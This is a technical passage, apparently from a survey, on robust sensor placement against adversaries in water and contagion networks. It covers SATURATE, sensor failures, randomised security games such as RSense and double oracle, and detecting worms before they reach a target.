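In the four-site example, the search starts with a target of c = 500, half of what monitors at all four sites would achieve. A monitor at s₁ meets the target in scenario 1 but leaves the payoff in scenario 2 at 0, so the truncated average is 250. A monitor at t₁ would raise the average only to 1. The algorithm picks s₁ and then s₂, and reaches 500 with two monitors. The same pair also meets higher targets, and the search converges to 1,000. Averaging without truncation would not always work. A fifth site that raised the payoff in scenario 1 from 1,000 to 3,000 would then increase the average more than s₂ would, although the payoff in scenario 2 would still be 0.

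### How many extra monitors it may need

Suppose some set of 20 monitors can detect all 3,424 scenarios, and the algorithm is looking for such a set. By the argument behind the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee, each monitor it adds detects at least a twentieth of the scenarios still missed, leaving at most 95% of them. After 159 monitors, fewer than one scenario remains, so all of them are detected.

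The number of monitors therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of scenarios. For general payoffs in whole numbers, Krause and colleagues prove that SATURATE matches the best worst-case value of any k monitors by using at most αk, where

α = 1 + ln(max_s Σ_i F_i({s})).

If each scenario scores 1 when detected and 0 otherwise, the sum is the number of scenarios a monitor at s would detect. If a monitor at the best site would detect 1,000 of them, α is about 7.9, and a defender with a budget of 20 may need 158 monitors.

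Measuring payoffs in finer units weakens the guarantee. Detection probabilities are not whole numbers, so the defender has to rescale them, for instance by counting in hundredths. If the best site detects those 1,000 scenarios with certainty, the sum becomes 100,000 and α rises to 12.5, which means 250 monitors for a budget of 20.

*Robust Submodular Maximization* (Cevher, 2016) describes a search that keeps two bounds. The lower bound is a target that the algorithm has reached with at most αk monitors. The upper bound is a target that the greedy step could not reach with αk monitors. If any k monitors could reach that target, the greedy step would have needed at most αk, so the failed attempt shows the defender that even the best placement of k monitors falls short of it.

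Krause and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a budget factor smaller than α by any fixed percentage, unless every problem in NP can be solved in time n^(log log n), which is barely slower than polynomial. They consider such fast algorithms unlikely. Even if the exponential-time hypothesis is false, these algorithms might not exist.

The lower bound concerns the hardest instances, and real networks may be much easier. In their experiments, Krause and colleagues set α to 1, which keeps SATURATE within the budget but gives up the guarantee, and it still did well. On a different problem, choosing rainfall measurement sites from 167 locations in the Pacific Northwest to limit the largest uncertainty anywhere, it did much better than the greedy algorithm. It also beat a carefully tuned search method when choosing 30 or more sites, and was five to ten times faster on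 larger problems.

SATURATE extends easily to sites with different costs. Step 3 then ranks sites by gain per unit of cost, and the guarantee holds with total cost in place of the number of monitors. SATURATE does not need the second run, ignoring costs, that CELF uses as a safeguard, because its guarantee allows it to exceed the budget.

### The water network under attack

Krause and colleagues tested SATURATE on the larger competition network, using the 3,424 scenarios that contaminate at least 10% of it. Without this restriction, an adversary might pick a leak that touches only a few nodes, and almost any placement of a few dozen sensors would miss it. The worst-case detection time would then be the same for nearly every placement.

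They compared SATURATE with the greedy algorithm and with simulated annealing, which repeatedly tries swapping a chosen site for an unchosen one and sometimes accepts a worse placement to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. The greedy algorithm did not reduce worst-case detection time at all with up to 30 sensors. Simulated annealing also did poorly on this measure, and SATURATE was clearly the best of the three. For the worst-case number of people affected, the greedy algorithm did reasonably well and simulated annealing sometimes beat SATURATE.

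The difference comes from the penalty for missing an outbreak. For detection time, every missed scenario counts as the full 48 hours of the simulation, so a placement that detects 3,423 scenarios and misses one has the same worst case as no sensors. The worst-case score stays at 48 hours until the placement covers every scenario, so it can't guide the greedy algorithm or simulated annealing toward better placements. SATURATE can make progress because its truncated average rises with each additional scenario covered.

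The number of people affected varies greatly between scenarios. Suppose three outbreaks would affect 20,000, 12,000 and 5,000 people if undetected. A sensor that catches the first early reduces the worst case to 12,000, and adding one that catches the second early reduces it to 5,000. The greedy algorithm can therefore choose each sensor by how much it reduces the worst case.

The population objective needs a different target for each scenario, because the defender wants to cap the number of people harmed in any scenario at c. An outbreak that would harm 20,000 people undetected then has a target of 20,000 − c people protected, and one that would harm fewer than c needs no sensor. If she instead maximized the smallest number of people protected in any scenario, the worst case would be a trivial leak that could never harm more than a handful. Krause and colleagues describe scenario-specific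 targets for a statistical problem in which the initial uncertainty differs between locations, and the guarantee on the budget still holds.

### What worst-case protection costs on average

A placement designed for the worst case may do worse against ordinary accidents. Krause and colleagues report that their worst-case placements still had reasonable average scores, while placements optimized for the average often had bad worst cases. Watson, Hart and Murray, in *Formulation and Optimization of Robust Sensor Placement Problems for Contaminant Warning Systems*, give exact figures for three real water networks. They simulated an injection at each junction where people draw water and counted the people who would fall ill, treating all injections as equally likely when computing the mean:

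| Junctions | Sensors | Lowest-mean placement: mean | Lowest-mean placement: worst | Worst-case placement: mean | Worst-case placement: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 400 | 5 | 143 | 1,249 | 162 | 605 |
| About 3,000 | 20 | 685 | 4,902 | 869 | 3,490 |
| About 12,000 | 20 | 320 | 4,780 | 463 | 3,079 |

In the smallest network, the worst-case placement halves the number of people who fall ill in the worst attack and raises the mean by 13%. In the other two networks, it reduces the worst case by 29% and 36%, and raises the mean by 27% and 45%.

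Part of this increase in the mean is avoidable. Many placements share the same worst-case value, and an algorithm that optimizes only the worst case picks one of them without regard to the mean. Watson and colleagues searched among placements with the same worst case for the lowest mean, and found one that raised the mean by 3% in the smallest network and one that raised it by 12% in the middle network. They did not repeat the search for the largest network, so the 45% increase there may be larger than necessary.

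SATURATE can also balance average and worst-case performance. The average payoff is submodular, so the defender can add it to the list of scenarios with its own target. Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, the longer version of their 2007 paper, show that the algorithm can make this trade-off near-optimally. *Robust Sensor Placement for Detecting Adversarial Contaminations in Water Distribution Systems* (2009) applies this to a network of more than 12,000 nodes and reports placements that perform well against both accidents and attacks.

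Another compromise is to ignore a small fraction of extreme scenarios, but this is a bad choice against an informed adversary, who will look for his target among them. Banks often measure risk by the loss that they exceed only 5% of the time, and Watson and colleagues tried minimizing the same measure for illness. In all three networks, the resulting placement had a higher worst case than the one that minimized the mean. In the largest, the worst attack made 5,794 people ill, compared with 4,780. Minimizing the average over the worst 5% of scenarios worked better. In the middle network, it reduced the worst case to 3,962 and raised the mean by only 10%.

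Whether a utility should pay for worst-case protection depends on how likely it thinks a deliberate attack is and how much it expects the attacker to know. With the lowest-mean placement in the middle network, 14 of the 1,621 injections make more than 3,500 people ill, so a random accident would be one of these less than 1% of the time. Watson and colleagues argue that these injections would be no harder for an attacker to carry out than the others. Keeping the network's layout and flow secret helps, but they think it cannot guarantee protection, because insiders know the system and trained engineers may be able to work out enough from outside.

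The worst case is also much harder to optimize than the mean. Watson and colleagues' commercial solver found the lowest-mean placement for the largest network in about 48 minutes, but had no proven answer for the worst case after 48 hours. Their faster search method, which swaps sites until no swap improves the placement, took 6.5 seconds per attempt for the mean and 4.4 hours for the worst case. They caution that researchers had worked on algorithms for the mean for decades, so some of this gap may close.

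### Sensors that fail or are disabled

An adversary who can see the sensors may also be able to disable some of them. In the three-site network, monitors at x and y detect every cascade, but if he disables either one, he can start a cascade that the other misses. With a third monitor at z, he can disable any one of the three and the other two will still detect every cascade.

Krause and colleagues, in their short paper on computer security, show that planning for sensor failures is the same max-min problem with more scenarios. If the sensors in a set B fail, the payoff from a placement A becomes F(A \ B), the payoff from the sensors that still work. This is submodular whenever F is, so the defender can treat each possible set of failures as a scenario and run SATURATE on the whole list. She can also prepare for a deliberate infection while some sensors fail at random, or for a random infection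 while an adversary disables some sensors.

The length of the list is a problem, since 12,527 sites give about 78 million pairs of sensors that the adversary might disable. *Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (Orlin, Schulz and Udwani, 2015) gives a way to avoid both the list and the extra monitors when outbreaks are random and only the failures are adversarial. The defender then has a single submodular payoff F, the average over outbreaks, and the adversary removes up to τ of the defender's k sensors. A constant approximation factor is possible because the failure scenarios all come from the same F.

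The plain greedy algorithm still fails when the adversary can remove only one sensor. Suppose there are k sensors to place. One site detects every outbreak, k other sites each detect a separate 1/k of the outbreaks, and the remaining k − 1 sites detect none. The greedy algorithm picks the first site. No other site then adds anything, so it may place the other sensors at the k − 1 sites that detect nothing. If the adversary disables the first sensor, the rest detect no outbreaks. With k = 20, sensors at the 20 sites that each detect 1/20 of the outbreaks would have kept 95% of the detection probability whichever one the adversary disabled.

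If the defender can put two sensors at the same site, she can protect against a failure by duplicating the first two greedy choices and placing the remaining sensors greedily. For one failure, Orlin and colleagues prove that this guarantees an approximation factor that approaches 63% as the budget grows and is at least 60% with 55 or more sensors. Duplicating only the first choice guarantees 50%, and duplicating every sensor guarantees about 39%, because half the sensors are then spares.

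Two duplicates are enough because of how the greedy algorithm orders its choices. Once the first two sensors are duplicated, the adversary does the most damage by removing a later one. Suppose this reduces the defender's payoff by 10%. Each of the first three greedy choices added at least that much when she made it, so together they account for at least 30% of the total. When the first few choices contribute this much, the guarantee for a greedy placement with a large budget rises from 63% to about 71% of the optimum. After losing a tenth of her payoff, she still has 64% of the optimum.

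If the defender cannot duplicate sensors, she can choose the best site first and then choose the others as if it were not there, so that they can compensate if the first sensor fails. This guarantees about 39% of the optimum when one sensor fails. Orlin and colleagues raise the guarantee to 55% by ignoring the first and second choices in turn, and only for as long as losing them would be serious. A slower version, which adds sensors in groups, gets arbitrarily close to 63%, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless P = NP.

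The guarantees are less practical when several sensors fail. Orlin and colleagues can approach 63% for any fixed number of failures, but coming within ten percentage points takes on the order of n^1000 payoff evaluations. Their fast algorithm guarantees about 39% as long as the number of failures is much smaller than the square root of the budget, which means well under ten failures with 100 sensors. A later paper, also titled *Robust Submodular Maximization* (2017), gives an algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee for larger numbers of failures.

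None of these factors holds if the adversary also chooses the outbreak. The problem then contains the original max-min problem as the case with no failures, so the set-cover argument applies and the defender again needs extra monitors. She also has to consider every combination of outbreak and failure, about 270 billion for the 3,424 water scenarios and any two disabled sensors.

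## Security games and randomised placement

SATURATE guards against an adversary who sees the monitors, but it may need more monitors than the budget allows. A defender who can hide and move her monitors can get a worst-case guarantee within the budget. In the three-site network, one fixed monitor has a worst-case value of 0. If the defender instead places it at x, y or z with equal probability, and the adversary must act before he learns the draw, she detects the outbreak with probability 2/3 wherever he starts it. This is because every cascade reaches two of the three sites.

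She cannot do better with one monitor. Suppose the adversary also picks his seed at random, with equal probability for a, b and c. A monitor at any site detects cascades from two of the three seeds, so any lottery over sites has a detection probability of 2/3 against him. Since this is an average over the three seeds, at least one seed has a detection probability of 2/3 or less, and he can start there. Her best worst-case detection probability is therefore exactly 2/3.

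Randomising makes the best of a small budget, but one attack in three still escapes, whereas a second fixed monitor would catch them all.

### Targets, coverage and commitment

Researchers who schedule guards and checkpoints had already studied hidden random choices of this kind. In a security game, as Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, defines it, a defender protects some of n targets and an attacker picks one to attack. Her plan gives each target i a coverage probability x_i, the chance that her draw protects it. If she receives r_i when he attacks target i while it is covered, and a smaller amount c_i when it is uncovered, an attack on i gives her on average

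x_i r_i + (1 − x_i) c_i.

In the three-site network, the targets are the seeds. A seed is covered if its cascade reaches the monitor, so placing the monitor at each site with equal probability covers every seed with probability 2/3.

The usual model is the Stackelberg game, in which she commits to a distribution and he replies to it. Commitment can be valuable in itself. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, give an example in which the leader chooses U or D and the follower chooses L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

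| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The leader gets more from U than from D whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the follower therefore expects her to play U, so he plays L and she gets 2. If she commits to D, he plays R and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a fair coin between U and D, he is indifferent between L and R. The usual assumption is that he breaks ties in her favour, so he plays R and she gets 3.5 on average.

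This advantage disappears in a zero-sum game, because she cannot steer him towards an outcome that is better for both of them. Whatever distribution she commits to, he replies with the scenario that gives her the lowest average payoff. Her best commitment is therefore the one that makes this lowest average as high as possible, which game theorists call her maximin strategy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value would be the same if he had to commit to a distribution over scenarios first and she replied to it:

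max over p of min over i of F_i(p) = min over q of max over A of F_q(A).

Here p is her distribution over placements, q is his distribution over scenarios, and F_i(p) and F_q(A) are the resulting average payoffs. The argument that the value is 2/3 used her lottery for the left side of this equation and his for the right.

The equation also implies that in a zero-sum game the same distribution is optimal for the defender whether or not the attacker knows it. This matters in practice because, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, some attackers may never study the defences, since surveillance is costly and undercover officers are hard to spot.

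### A linear program with too many columns

Write p_A for the probability that she draws the set A. Her best randomised placement solves the following linear program:

maximize v
subject to Σ_A p_A F_i(A) ≥ v for every scenario i,
Σ_A p_A = 1, and p_A ≥ 0 for every A.

The sums run over all sets of k sites. Each scenario's constraint keeps v from exceeding her average payoff in that scenario, so the largest possible v is the best worst-case value. For the three-site network with one monitor, the constraints for seeds a, b and c are

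p_x + p_z ≥ v, p_x + p_y ≥ v, and p_y + p_z ≥ v.

Adding them gives 2 ≥ 3v, which is the upper bound of 2/3 again.

The program has a variable for every placement, and 20 sensors can be placed among 12,527 sites in more than 10^63 ways. Almost all of these placements can have probability zero. Xu notes that a game with n targets has an optimal plan that mixes at most n + 1 placements. The same reasoning gives at most 3,425 placements for the 3,424 water scenarios, but finding them is difficult.

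The double oracle method starts with a few placements and a few scenarios and solves the small game restricted to them. It then calls two best-response oracles. One finds the defender's best placement, out of all of them, against the adversary's current mixture of scenarios, and the other finds the adversary's best scenario against the defender's current mixture of placements. The method adds both replies to the small game and solves it again. When neither oracle finds an improvement, the solution of the small game also solves the full one.

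The three-site network, starting with only site x and seed a, takes five rounds (if we break ties suitably):

| Round | Her sites so far | His seeds so far | Her best plan in the small game | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | a | x | Seed c, which x misses |
| 2 | x | a, c | x | Site y, which detects c |
| 3 | x, y | a, c | x or y, half the time each | Site z, which detects both a and c |
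| 4 | x, y, z | a, c | z | Seed b, which z misses |
| 5 | x, y, z | a, b, c | Each site a third of the time | Nothing |

Here the method ends up listing every site and every seed. Wilder (2017) warns in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* that this can also happen in large games, making the running time exponential. Tsai, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) say in *Game-Theoretic Target Selection in Contagion-Based Domains* that the lists usually stay much shorter, but nobody has a general bound on the number of rounds.

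Her oracle has to find the best placement against a known mixture of scenarios, which is the random-outbreak problem and is NP-hard. Tsai and colleagues prove that an approximate oracle still guarantees her a fraction of the best worst-case value, v*. Suppose the oracle always achieves at least a fraction α of the best reply's payoff. The method stops when the oracle finds no improvement, so her payoff at that point is at least α times that of the best reply to his mixture. The best reply earns at least v*, because her optimal plan earns at least v* against anything he does. Her payoff is therefore at least αv*. With the greedy algorithm as her oracle, α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

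The proof needs the adversary's oracle to be exact. Otherwise the oracle might miss a scenario in which the defender gets less. An exact oracle is easy to build for the water network, because a computer can check all 3,424 scenarios one by one. Building one becomes difficult when the adversary can combine several seeds or, as in a later section, adjust the edges.

### What stays hard when the defender randomises

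Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr worked out when an efficient algorithm can find the exact optimum. In their model each resource, such as an air marshal, covers a set of targets at once, such as an outbound flight and a return flight. The answer depends on the size of these sets and on whether all resources can cover the same ones:

| | One target each | Two targets, one from each of two groups | Any two targets | Three or more targets |
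|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical resources | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Different resources | Efficient | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The NP-hard cases remain NP-hard in zero-sum games. Monitors that can be placed at any site are identical resources, and each covers the seeds whose cascades reach it. Every monitor in the three-site network covers two seeds, so larger networks of the same type can be solved efficiently. A sensor in a water network may detect hundreds of scenarios, so that problem belongs in the last column.

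The short proof for three targets uses an example with 30 seeds, ten monitors and a list of sites that each detect exactly three seeds. The defender can reach a value of 1 only if every set in her lottery detects all 30 seeds. The ten sites in each set must then divide the seeds among them with no overlap. Deciding whether ten such sites exist is exact cover by 3-sets, a standard NP-hard problem.

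She cannot always avoid listing placements by working with the probability of a monitor at each site. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with an example that amounts to two separate copies of the three-site network and three monitors. Suppose each of the six sites gets a monitor half the time. Every seed's cascade reaches two sites, so it meets one monitor on average, and a program that tracks only these averages would report certain detection. But three monitors cannot cover all six seeds, because one copy gets at most one monitor, which misses a seed. The highest detection probability she can guarantee is 5/6. She achieves it by tossing a coin to decide which copy gets two monitors and which gets one, then picking the sites within each copy at random.

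Xu proves that, for any fixed collection of feasible placements, an efficient algorithm can solve the zero-sum game for all payoffs if and only if an efficient algorithm can find the defender's best reply to any mixture of attacks. To solve the game using best replies, Xu uses the dual linear program, which computes the attacker's best mixture. This program has only a few variables but one constraint for every placement. A single call to the best-reply algorithm either confirms that all the constraints hold or finds one that fails, so known methods can solve the program efficiently.

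Conversely, any efficient way of computing the equilibrium would yield an efficient way of computing the best reply. An algorithm that could solve the game for all payoffs could also test which combinations of coverage probabilities are achievable, and a classical theorem turns such a test into a method for finding the best placement. When each resource covers several targets, the best reply is a maximum-coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so computing the equilibrium is NP-hard too. Xu's result assumes that a target is either covered or uncovered, so it fits detection likelihood better than detection time, where the payoff also depends on which monitor the cascade reaches first.

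With randomised placements, the exact optimum is therefore still NP-hard to compute, but it is much easier to approximate. With fixed placements, the best worst-case value is 1 if a perfect cover exists and 0 otherwise, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fraction of it. With randomised placements, the drop can be small. If ten monitors can cover at most 29 of the 30 seeds, and she can miss each seed equally often, the value is 29/30. An algorithm that guarantees 63% of the optimum does not have to distinguish 29/30 from 1, so it would not solve the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a perfect cover exists.

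### RSense

*Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments* (Krause, Roper and Golovin, 2011) introduces RSense, an efficient algorithm that comes close to this 63%. The algorithm applies whenever the payoff in each scenario is submodular. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) proves a guarantee for a very similar method.

The algorithm simulates a repeated game in which the adversary learns from experience. It keeps a weight for each of the m scenarios, all equal at the start, and in each of T rounds it does three things:

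1. It divides the weights by their sum to get a probability q_t(i) for each scenario i.
2. It places k monitors greedily for the weighted average Σ_i q_t(i) F_i(A), and calls the result A_t.
3. It multiplies the weight of each scenario i by exp(−η F_i(A_t)), where η is a small positive number. Scenarios that A_t handles well lose weight, so the next placement attends more to the others.

The randomised placement is a draw from A_1 to A_T with equal probability.

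On the three-site network with one monitor, all sites score equally in the first round. Say the algorithm picks x, which detects cascades from a and b. Seed c then has the largest weight, so the algorithm next picks y or z. If it picks y, the monitors have now detected b twice and a and c once each, so it then picks z, which detects a and c. The three weights are then equal again and the cycle repeats. After any multiple of three rounds, the algorithm has picked each site a third of the time, which is the optimal plan.

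### Why averaging greedy replies works

Assume that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let v* be the value of the best randomised placement, and let g_t = Σ_i q_t(i) F_i(A_t) be the weighted payoff in round t.

The first part of the proof shows that g_t ≥ (1 − 1/e)v* for every t. The best randomised placement earns at least v* in every scenario, so its average payoff under the weights q_t is also at least v*. At least one of the sets it might draw must therefore have a weighted average payoff of at least v*. A weighted average of submodular payoffs is submodular, so the greedy algorithm finds a set with at least 1 − 1/e of the best set's payoff.

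It remains to show that no single scenario does much worse than these weighted averages. Let W_t be the sum of the weights at the start of round t, so that W_1 = m. In each round the sum shrinks by the factor

W_{t+1} / W_t = Σ_i q_t(i) exp(−η F_i(A_t)) ≤ exp(−η g_t + η²/8).

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for quantities between 0 and 1. After T rounds the sum of the weights is therefore at most m · exp(−η Σ_t g_t + Tη²/8). It is also at least as large as the weight of any one scenario i, which is exp(−η Σ_t F_i(A_t)). Comparing the two, taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

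(1/T) Σ_t F_i(A_t) ≥ (1/T) Σ_t g_t − ln m / (ηT) − η/8.

The left side is her average payoff in scenario i when she draws one of the T placements at random. The last two terms are the error, which is smallest when η = √(8 ln m / T). It then equals √(ln m / 2T). Combining the two parts, her payoff in every scenario is at least

(1 − 1/e) v* − √(ln m / 2T).

With 3,424 scenarios, ln m is about 8.14, and an error of 0.05 takes about 1,630 rounds. Chen and colleagues state a looser error bound of √(2 ln m / T), which would require four times as many. They also compare the result with the best fixed placement, whose value is 0 in the three-site network with one monitor, so the guarantee would be trivial there. The argument above shows that the comparison with the best randomised placement also holds.

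This computation is practical. Each round is one greedy run, and the run on 3.6 million water scenarios described earlier took less than an hour. If running time is proportional to the number of scenarios, 1,630 runs on 3,424 scenarios would take less than two hours.

The error matters most when the adversary is hard to catch. With an error of 0.05, the guarantee is about 0.46 if the best randomised placement detects each scenario with probability at least 0.8, but there is no guarantee if that best value is below 0.08. Keeping a useful guarantee then requires a smaller error, and the number of rounds has to grow with the inverse square of the best value. No polynomial-time algorithm can improve the factor of 1 − 1/e unless P = NP, because a list with a single scenario is the random-outbreak problem.

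A defender can also turn a randomised plan into a fixed one by installing every monitor that appears in any of the draws. Chen and colleagues show that the resulting plan reaches nearly 1 − 1/e of the best fixed value τ with at most k ln m / (τε²) monitors, where ε controls the error. For a budget of k = 20, τ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 65,000 monitors, or five for every node in the water network. SATURATE's bound is far lower, at 158, so RSense is mainly useful to a defender who can randomise.

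RSense also keeps a weight for each scenario, so the list of scenarios must be short. An adversary who can choose any three seeds among 12,527 nodes has more than 300 billion options. Wilder's algorithm, EQUATOR, does not need a list. It searches for a probability of placing a monitor at each site, treating the sites as independent, and then converts these probabilities into random sets of exactly k monitors. To model the adversary, it needs only a routine that finds his best reply to independently placed monitors.

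Treating the sites as independent can multiply the detection probability by another factor as low as 1 − 1/e. If an outbreak reaches all of 100 sites, a defender who always monitors exactly one of them detects it every time. If each site instead gets a monitor independently with probability 1/100, no site has a monitor about 37% of the time. EQUATOR's overall guarantee is (1 − 1/e)², or about 40% of the optimum, minus a small error.

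### The draw has to stay secret and fresh

All these values assume that the adversary commits to an attack before he can learn the randomly drawn placement. Xu gives the usual justification for guards, that an attacker has to plan before the day's deployment exists. This justification doesn't apply to buried water sensors, which are already in place when the attacker plans.

A possible leak reduces the detection probability in proportion to the chance that it happens. Suppose the adversary in the three-site network learns the drawn placement with probability λ and otherwise knows only the odds. He always escapes when he knows the placement, so the detection probability is (1 − λ) · 2/3. A 10% chance of a leak reduces it from 67% to 60%.

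The defender must also be able to draw a new site for the monitor, because an attack can reveal the current one. If the attacker starts a cascade at a and no alarm sounds, he knows that the only monitor is at y, because a monitor at x or z would have detected the cascade. He can then keep attacking from a undetected until she moves the monitor. If she draws a new site after every attempt, his chance of escaping three times in a row is only 1/27.

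RSense's intended uses fit these conditions. Krause, Roper and Golovin meant it for mobile sensors, such as drones, and for networks of installed sensors that an operator manages. A utility could, for example, install sensors at many sites but switch on only a few at a time. It would save on power and analysis but would still have to buy all the sensors.

### Airports and ports

An and Tambe (2012) list several systems that use security games to randomise security schedules. ARMOR has randomised road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007, and IRIS has scheduled US air marshals since 2009. PROTECT began to schedule Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011 and later in New York. These deployments show that agencies can compute random schedules at a useful scale and are willing to follow them. In the survey *Physical security to cybersecurity*,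 the developers also report that their algorithms improved on schedules designed by people.

The deployments provide much less evidence about attackers. Attacks on airports and ports are rare, so a decade without one would not show that the schedules deterred anyone or that potential attackers had studied them. Korzhyk and colleagues therefore leave open whether the attacker conducts surveillance. PROTECT relaxes the assumption that the attacker always responds perfectly. It uses a quantal-response model, in which he is more likely to choose better targets but sometimes chooses worse ones.

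The airport and air-marshal games are also not zero-sum, because an attacker may care about things that matter little to the defender, such as propaganda value. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues give an example with three targets and one guard. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker, depending on the target, and 0 if the attack succeeds. The attacker only wants to avoid capture.

The defender's maximin plan covers the three targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantees her 6/11 whatever the attacker does. If she trusts the model of his motives, she can instead cover all three almost equally, with the third slightly below the others. If the model is right, he attacks the third target and she gets nearly 1, but if he attacks the first, she gets only about 1/3. A monitoring plan that treats the game as zero-sum gives up this possible gain for a guarantee that does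 not depend on knowing what the attacker wants.

The usual results also don't automatically carry over to several simultaneous attacks. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) shows that computing the defender's best commitment is NP-hard when the attacker can hit more than one target. This attacker corresponds to an outbreak adversary with several seeds, except that the adversary's cascades may also overlap.

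### Blocking a cascade with another cascade

In the guard and patrol games above, an attack stays where it happens. *Security Games for Controlling Contagion* (Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe, 2012) introduced a game in which the attack spreads and the defender spreads a competing influence to block it. Its example is counterinsurgency in Afghanistan, where insurgents and peacekeepers each try to win over local leaders, who then influence other leaders.

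Both players choose a fixed number of starting nodes, and the two influences spread at the same time under the independent cascade model. A leader joins the side that reaches him first, and a coin toss decides ties. The attacker's payoff is the expected number of leaders he wins, and the defender's is the negative of that number. Because the defender's influence spreads, each of her starting nodes can stop the attack at nodes she did not choose, whereas a monitor only raises an alarm.

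In the longer 2014 paper, Tsai and colleagues solve this game with double oracle and compare several oracles. The exact one tries every possible set. The greedy one estimates each node's gain from thousands of simulated cascades. A faster one, called LSMI, replaces the simulations with an estimate based on short, likely paths near each node. The fastest ranks nodes by PageRank, the measure of connectedness that search engines use for web pages. The size of network that each pair of oracles could handle in about 20 minutes varied enormously:

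| Defender's oracle | Attacker's oracle | Nodes | Starting nodes per player | Guarantee for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 15 | 3 | Optimal, apart from simulation error |
| Greedy | Exact | 20 | 3 | 63% |
| Greedy | Greedy | 100 | 3 | None |
| LSMI | LSMI | 450 | 20 | None |
| PageRank | PageRank | Over 1,000 | 20 | None |

A single battalion is responsible for a network of 300 to 500 leaders and has five to 30 teams. No combination with a guarantee handles a problem close to that size.

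The 63% guarantee applies to the number of leaders the attacker fails to win, because the defender's payoffs are negative and 63% of the best one would make no sense. If there are 100 leaders and the defender's best plan holds the attacker to ten, the guarantee still allows a plan that lets him win 43. It also requires both sides' influence to cross each link with the same probability, since the greedy algorithm otherwise loses its own guarantee.

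On networks of up to 20 nodes, Tsai and colleagues could compute the attacker's exact best reply, and most of the heuristic plans were indistinguishable from the optimal ones. The exceptions all used PageRank for the defender. PageRank was nearly as good as LSMI on the leadership networks, where tight clusters make many nodes interchangeable, but noticeably worse on sparser networks with a few highly connected nodes. On networks of 80 to 240 nodes, the four fastest combinations each improved the defender's result by at least 30 to 40% compared with having no defender. These larger tests used a greedy attacker, so a cleverer one might do more damage.

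How much the defender should randomise also depended on how easily influence spread. When it spread poorly, most of the nodes the attacker gained were his starting nodes, so the LSMI defender randomised over many more nodes to try to hit them.

### Covers, packings and unequal components

Inspecting a network of pipes or cables is a simpler game, because a detector can notice a failure that has not spread. *Resilient Design of Networked Infrastructure Systems*, a poster on joint work with Dahan, describes an attacker who disrupts one or more links and a defender who places a limited number of detectors, each able to monitor a set of links. Both players randomise, and the poster characterises their equilibrium strategies using a minimum set cover and a maximum set packing.

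A set cover is a group of detector sites that together monitor every link. Suppose the smallest one has c sites and the defender has k detectors, with k less than c. If she places them at k of these sites, chosen at random, she monitors each link with probability at least k/c. A packing is a group of links, no two of which can be monitored from the same site. If the largest one has d links and the attacker picks one of them at random, k detectors detect the attack with probability at most k/d. The value of the game therefore lies between k/c and k/d, and when c equals d both strategies are optimal.

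In the three-site network, two sites cover all the seeds, so c is 2. Any two seeds share a site, so d is 1. With one monitor, the bounds are 1/2 and 1, and the true value is 2/3. The bounds are loose because they come from such simple strategies.

The lower bound gives the defender another use for SATURATE. If the algorithm finds 158 sites that together detect every scenario, but she can operate only 20 sensors, she can place them at 20 of those sites chosen at random and detect each scenario with probability at least 20/158, or about 13%. RSense may well find a better randomised placement, but this one requires no further computation.

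Covers and packings treat all links as equally important, even though losing a hospital's supply is worse than losing a car wash's. *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels* (2023) argues that earlier work on both fixed and randomised sensing neglected these differences, although a strategic attacker will look for the most critical unmonitored components.

A small example shows how much this can change the plan. Suppose undetected attacks on three components would cause losses of 6, 3 and 1, and one monitor can watch one component at a time. Watching each a third of the time leaves an expected loss of 4 if the adversary attacks the first. The best plan is to watch the first component two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, which limits the expected loss to 2. The third needs no monitoring, because even an undetected attack there causes a loss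 of only 1.

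## Attackers who must reach a target undetected

A worm built to sabotage one machine usually fails if anyone notices it before it reaches its target, because once defenders have a sample, they can update antivirus software to detect it and patch the flaws it exploits. Gauss, which spied on customers of Lebanese banks, avoided detection by spreading only locally.

Haghtalab and colleagues modeled this race between infection and detection as a placement problem in 2015 and extended the results in 2017. Their network has one target node t, a set S of nodes where the attacker can start, and a set C of sites where the defender can place up to k monitors. The attacker can never start at the target, which might be a server behind a firewall or a control system without an internet connection, which a worm can reach only on a USB drive.

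### Who gets there first

The defender's payoff from a set of monitors M, when the cascade starts at s, is

U(M, s) = the probability that the cascade reaches a monitor in M before it reaches t.

The attacker wins if the cascade reaches a monitor and the target in the same step. In the three-node network used earlier, edges run from s to u, from u to t and from s to t, each with probability 1/2. A monitor at u detects half of all cascades from s, but detection is in time only if the first step infects u and not t, so the defender's payoff is 1/4. In the repeated model, where infected nodes keep trying, the payoff is 1/3, because the first round with a new infection is equally likely to infect u alone, t alone or both, and the defender wins only if it infects u alone.

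In the ordinary model, a quarter of the cascades in this example die out without reaching either node. The definition above does not count these as successes for the defender. But Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm estimates the probability that a cascade does not reach the target before it reaches a monitor, which counts them as successes and gives a payoff of 1/2. The theorems hold under either definition, but the choice affects how to interpret the experiments.

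### Seeds drawn at random

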